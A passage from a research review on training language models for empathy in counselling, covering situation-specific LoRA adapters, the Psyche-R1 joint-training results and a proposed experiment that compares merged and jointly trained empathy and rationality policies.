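Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, trained separate experts for different situations instead of different attributes. They analysed 672 conversations in which people rated how much empathy they wanted from an AI assistant and how much they felt they had received. People wanted much more empathy when discussing a personal crisis than when learning a skill. The researchers therefore trained four low-rank adapters, one each for personal and distressing situations, learning, career problems, and writing or other work tasks. They trained each adapter on conversations that GPT-4o had rewritten to show the right kind of empathy for its situation.

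On Llama-3-8B, the adapter for distressing situations scored 0.87 out of 1 for matching the intended empathy. The model scored 0.66 when a system prompt described that empathy instead, and 0.27 with no guidance. The system prompt also became less effective as conversations grew longer, while the adapters stayed fairly consistent.

The researchers designed the intended patterns themselves, so a high score shows that an adapter learned their design. They also report that the adapters closed 73% of the gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they received. But that figure relies on a reward model's estimates of the empathy in the adapters' replies, and those estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.43.

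Shayegani and colleagues trained and tested each adapter separately and left combining them to future work. Like MOPD, their approach uses one expert for each kind of conversation, so the adapter for distressing situations would have to handle both comfort and reasoning.

### Psyche-R1: one model for empathy and reasoning

In *Psyche-R1*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single Chinese model on 73,000 empathetic dialogues and 75,000 psychology questions with worked reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it first on the dialogues and the easier questions. They then used GRPO to train it on the hard questions, which three other language models had all answered incorrectly.

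Dai and colleagues also trained versions on each kind of data alone. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from China's national examination for psychological counsellors.

| Training data | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.9% |
| Empathetic dialogues | 51.1% |
| Reasoning questions | 55.7% |
| Both | 73.1% |
| Both, with other public data | 74.4% |

Training on empathetic dialogues alone lowered exam accuracy by 6.8 points, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth training increased errors. Adding reasoning questions more than reversed the loss. The model trained on both datasets scored 24 points higher than the 48.9% expected from adding their separate effects. Merging two specialists that had each become worse at the exam would be unlikely to produce this gain, so the result favours joint training when each kind of data helps the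 model learn from the other.

This explanation is uncertain, however. Oddly, training on 75,000 psychology questions lowered a model's score on a psychology exam, and Dai and colleagues do not explain why. The joint version also trained on about twice as much data as either of the others.

GPT-4o scored Psyche-R1 and several other models on 200 counselling examples. Psyche-R1 had the highest scores for emotional empathy (2.33, up from 1.52 for its base model) and cognitive empathy (2.69, up from 2.00), and came second on conversation strategy. Dai and colleagues did not report these scores for the version trained only on dialogues, so the reasoning data may have raised or lowered Psyche-R1's empathy scores. Answering exam questions is a different skill from helping a distressed person examine a belief.

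In other single policies, empathy also improved alongside related skills. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) describes models trained to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to accept difficult thoughts and act on their values. The models trained on preference pairs scored highest on both empathy and fidelity to the therapy, while those trained only to imitate examples scored lowest on both. *RLVER* (2025) used a reward based on a simulated user's emotions and found that models that reasoned before replying tended to do better on empathy and insight. Models that replied directly may be better at suggesting practical steps.

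### The missing test of empathy and rationality

None of these studies trained one policy for empathy and another for rationality and then combined them. No such study seems to have been published, although one may exist under different terms. Besides the equal compute and repeated runs that any comparison of merging and mixing needs, a direct test would require several things specific to counselling:

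1. Collect messages in which people describe both a feeling and a belief, and ask clinicians whether each belief is distorted. Some of the beliefs should be accurate. Otherwise, a policy that challenges everything would seem rational.
2. Train one specialist to validate feelings and another to examine beliefs, then score each on both attributes. If neither specialist makes the other attribute worse, the test contains no conflict for the combination to resolve.
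3. Combine the specialists by averaging parameters at several coefficients, by multiplying next-token probabilities and by distillation. Compare the results with policies trained jointly on a weighted sum and on the product of the two rewards.
4. Count how many individual replies reach a minimum score on both attributes, instead of relying on averages.
5. Continue the conversations for several turns and check whether the person feels better and whether they still hold the distorted belief.
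6. Ask clinicians to compare the best combined policy directly with the best jointly trained one, without knowing which is which.

The clinical comparison would need more posts than Beikzadeh and colleagues used. If the majority of clinicians preferred one policy on 60% of posts, researchers would need about 190 posts without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figure were 55%, they would need about 780.
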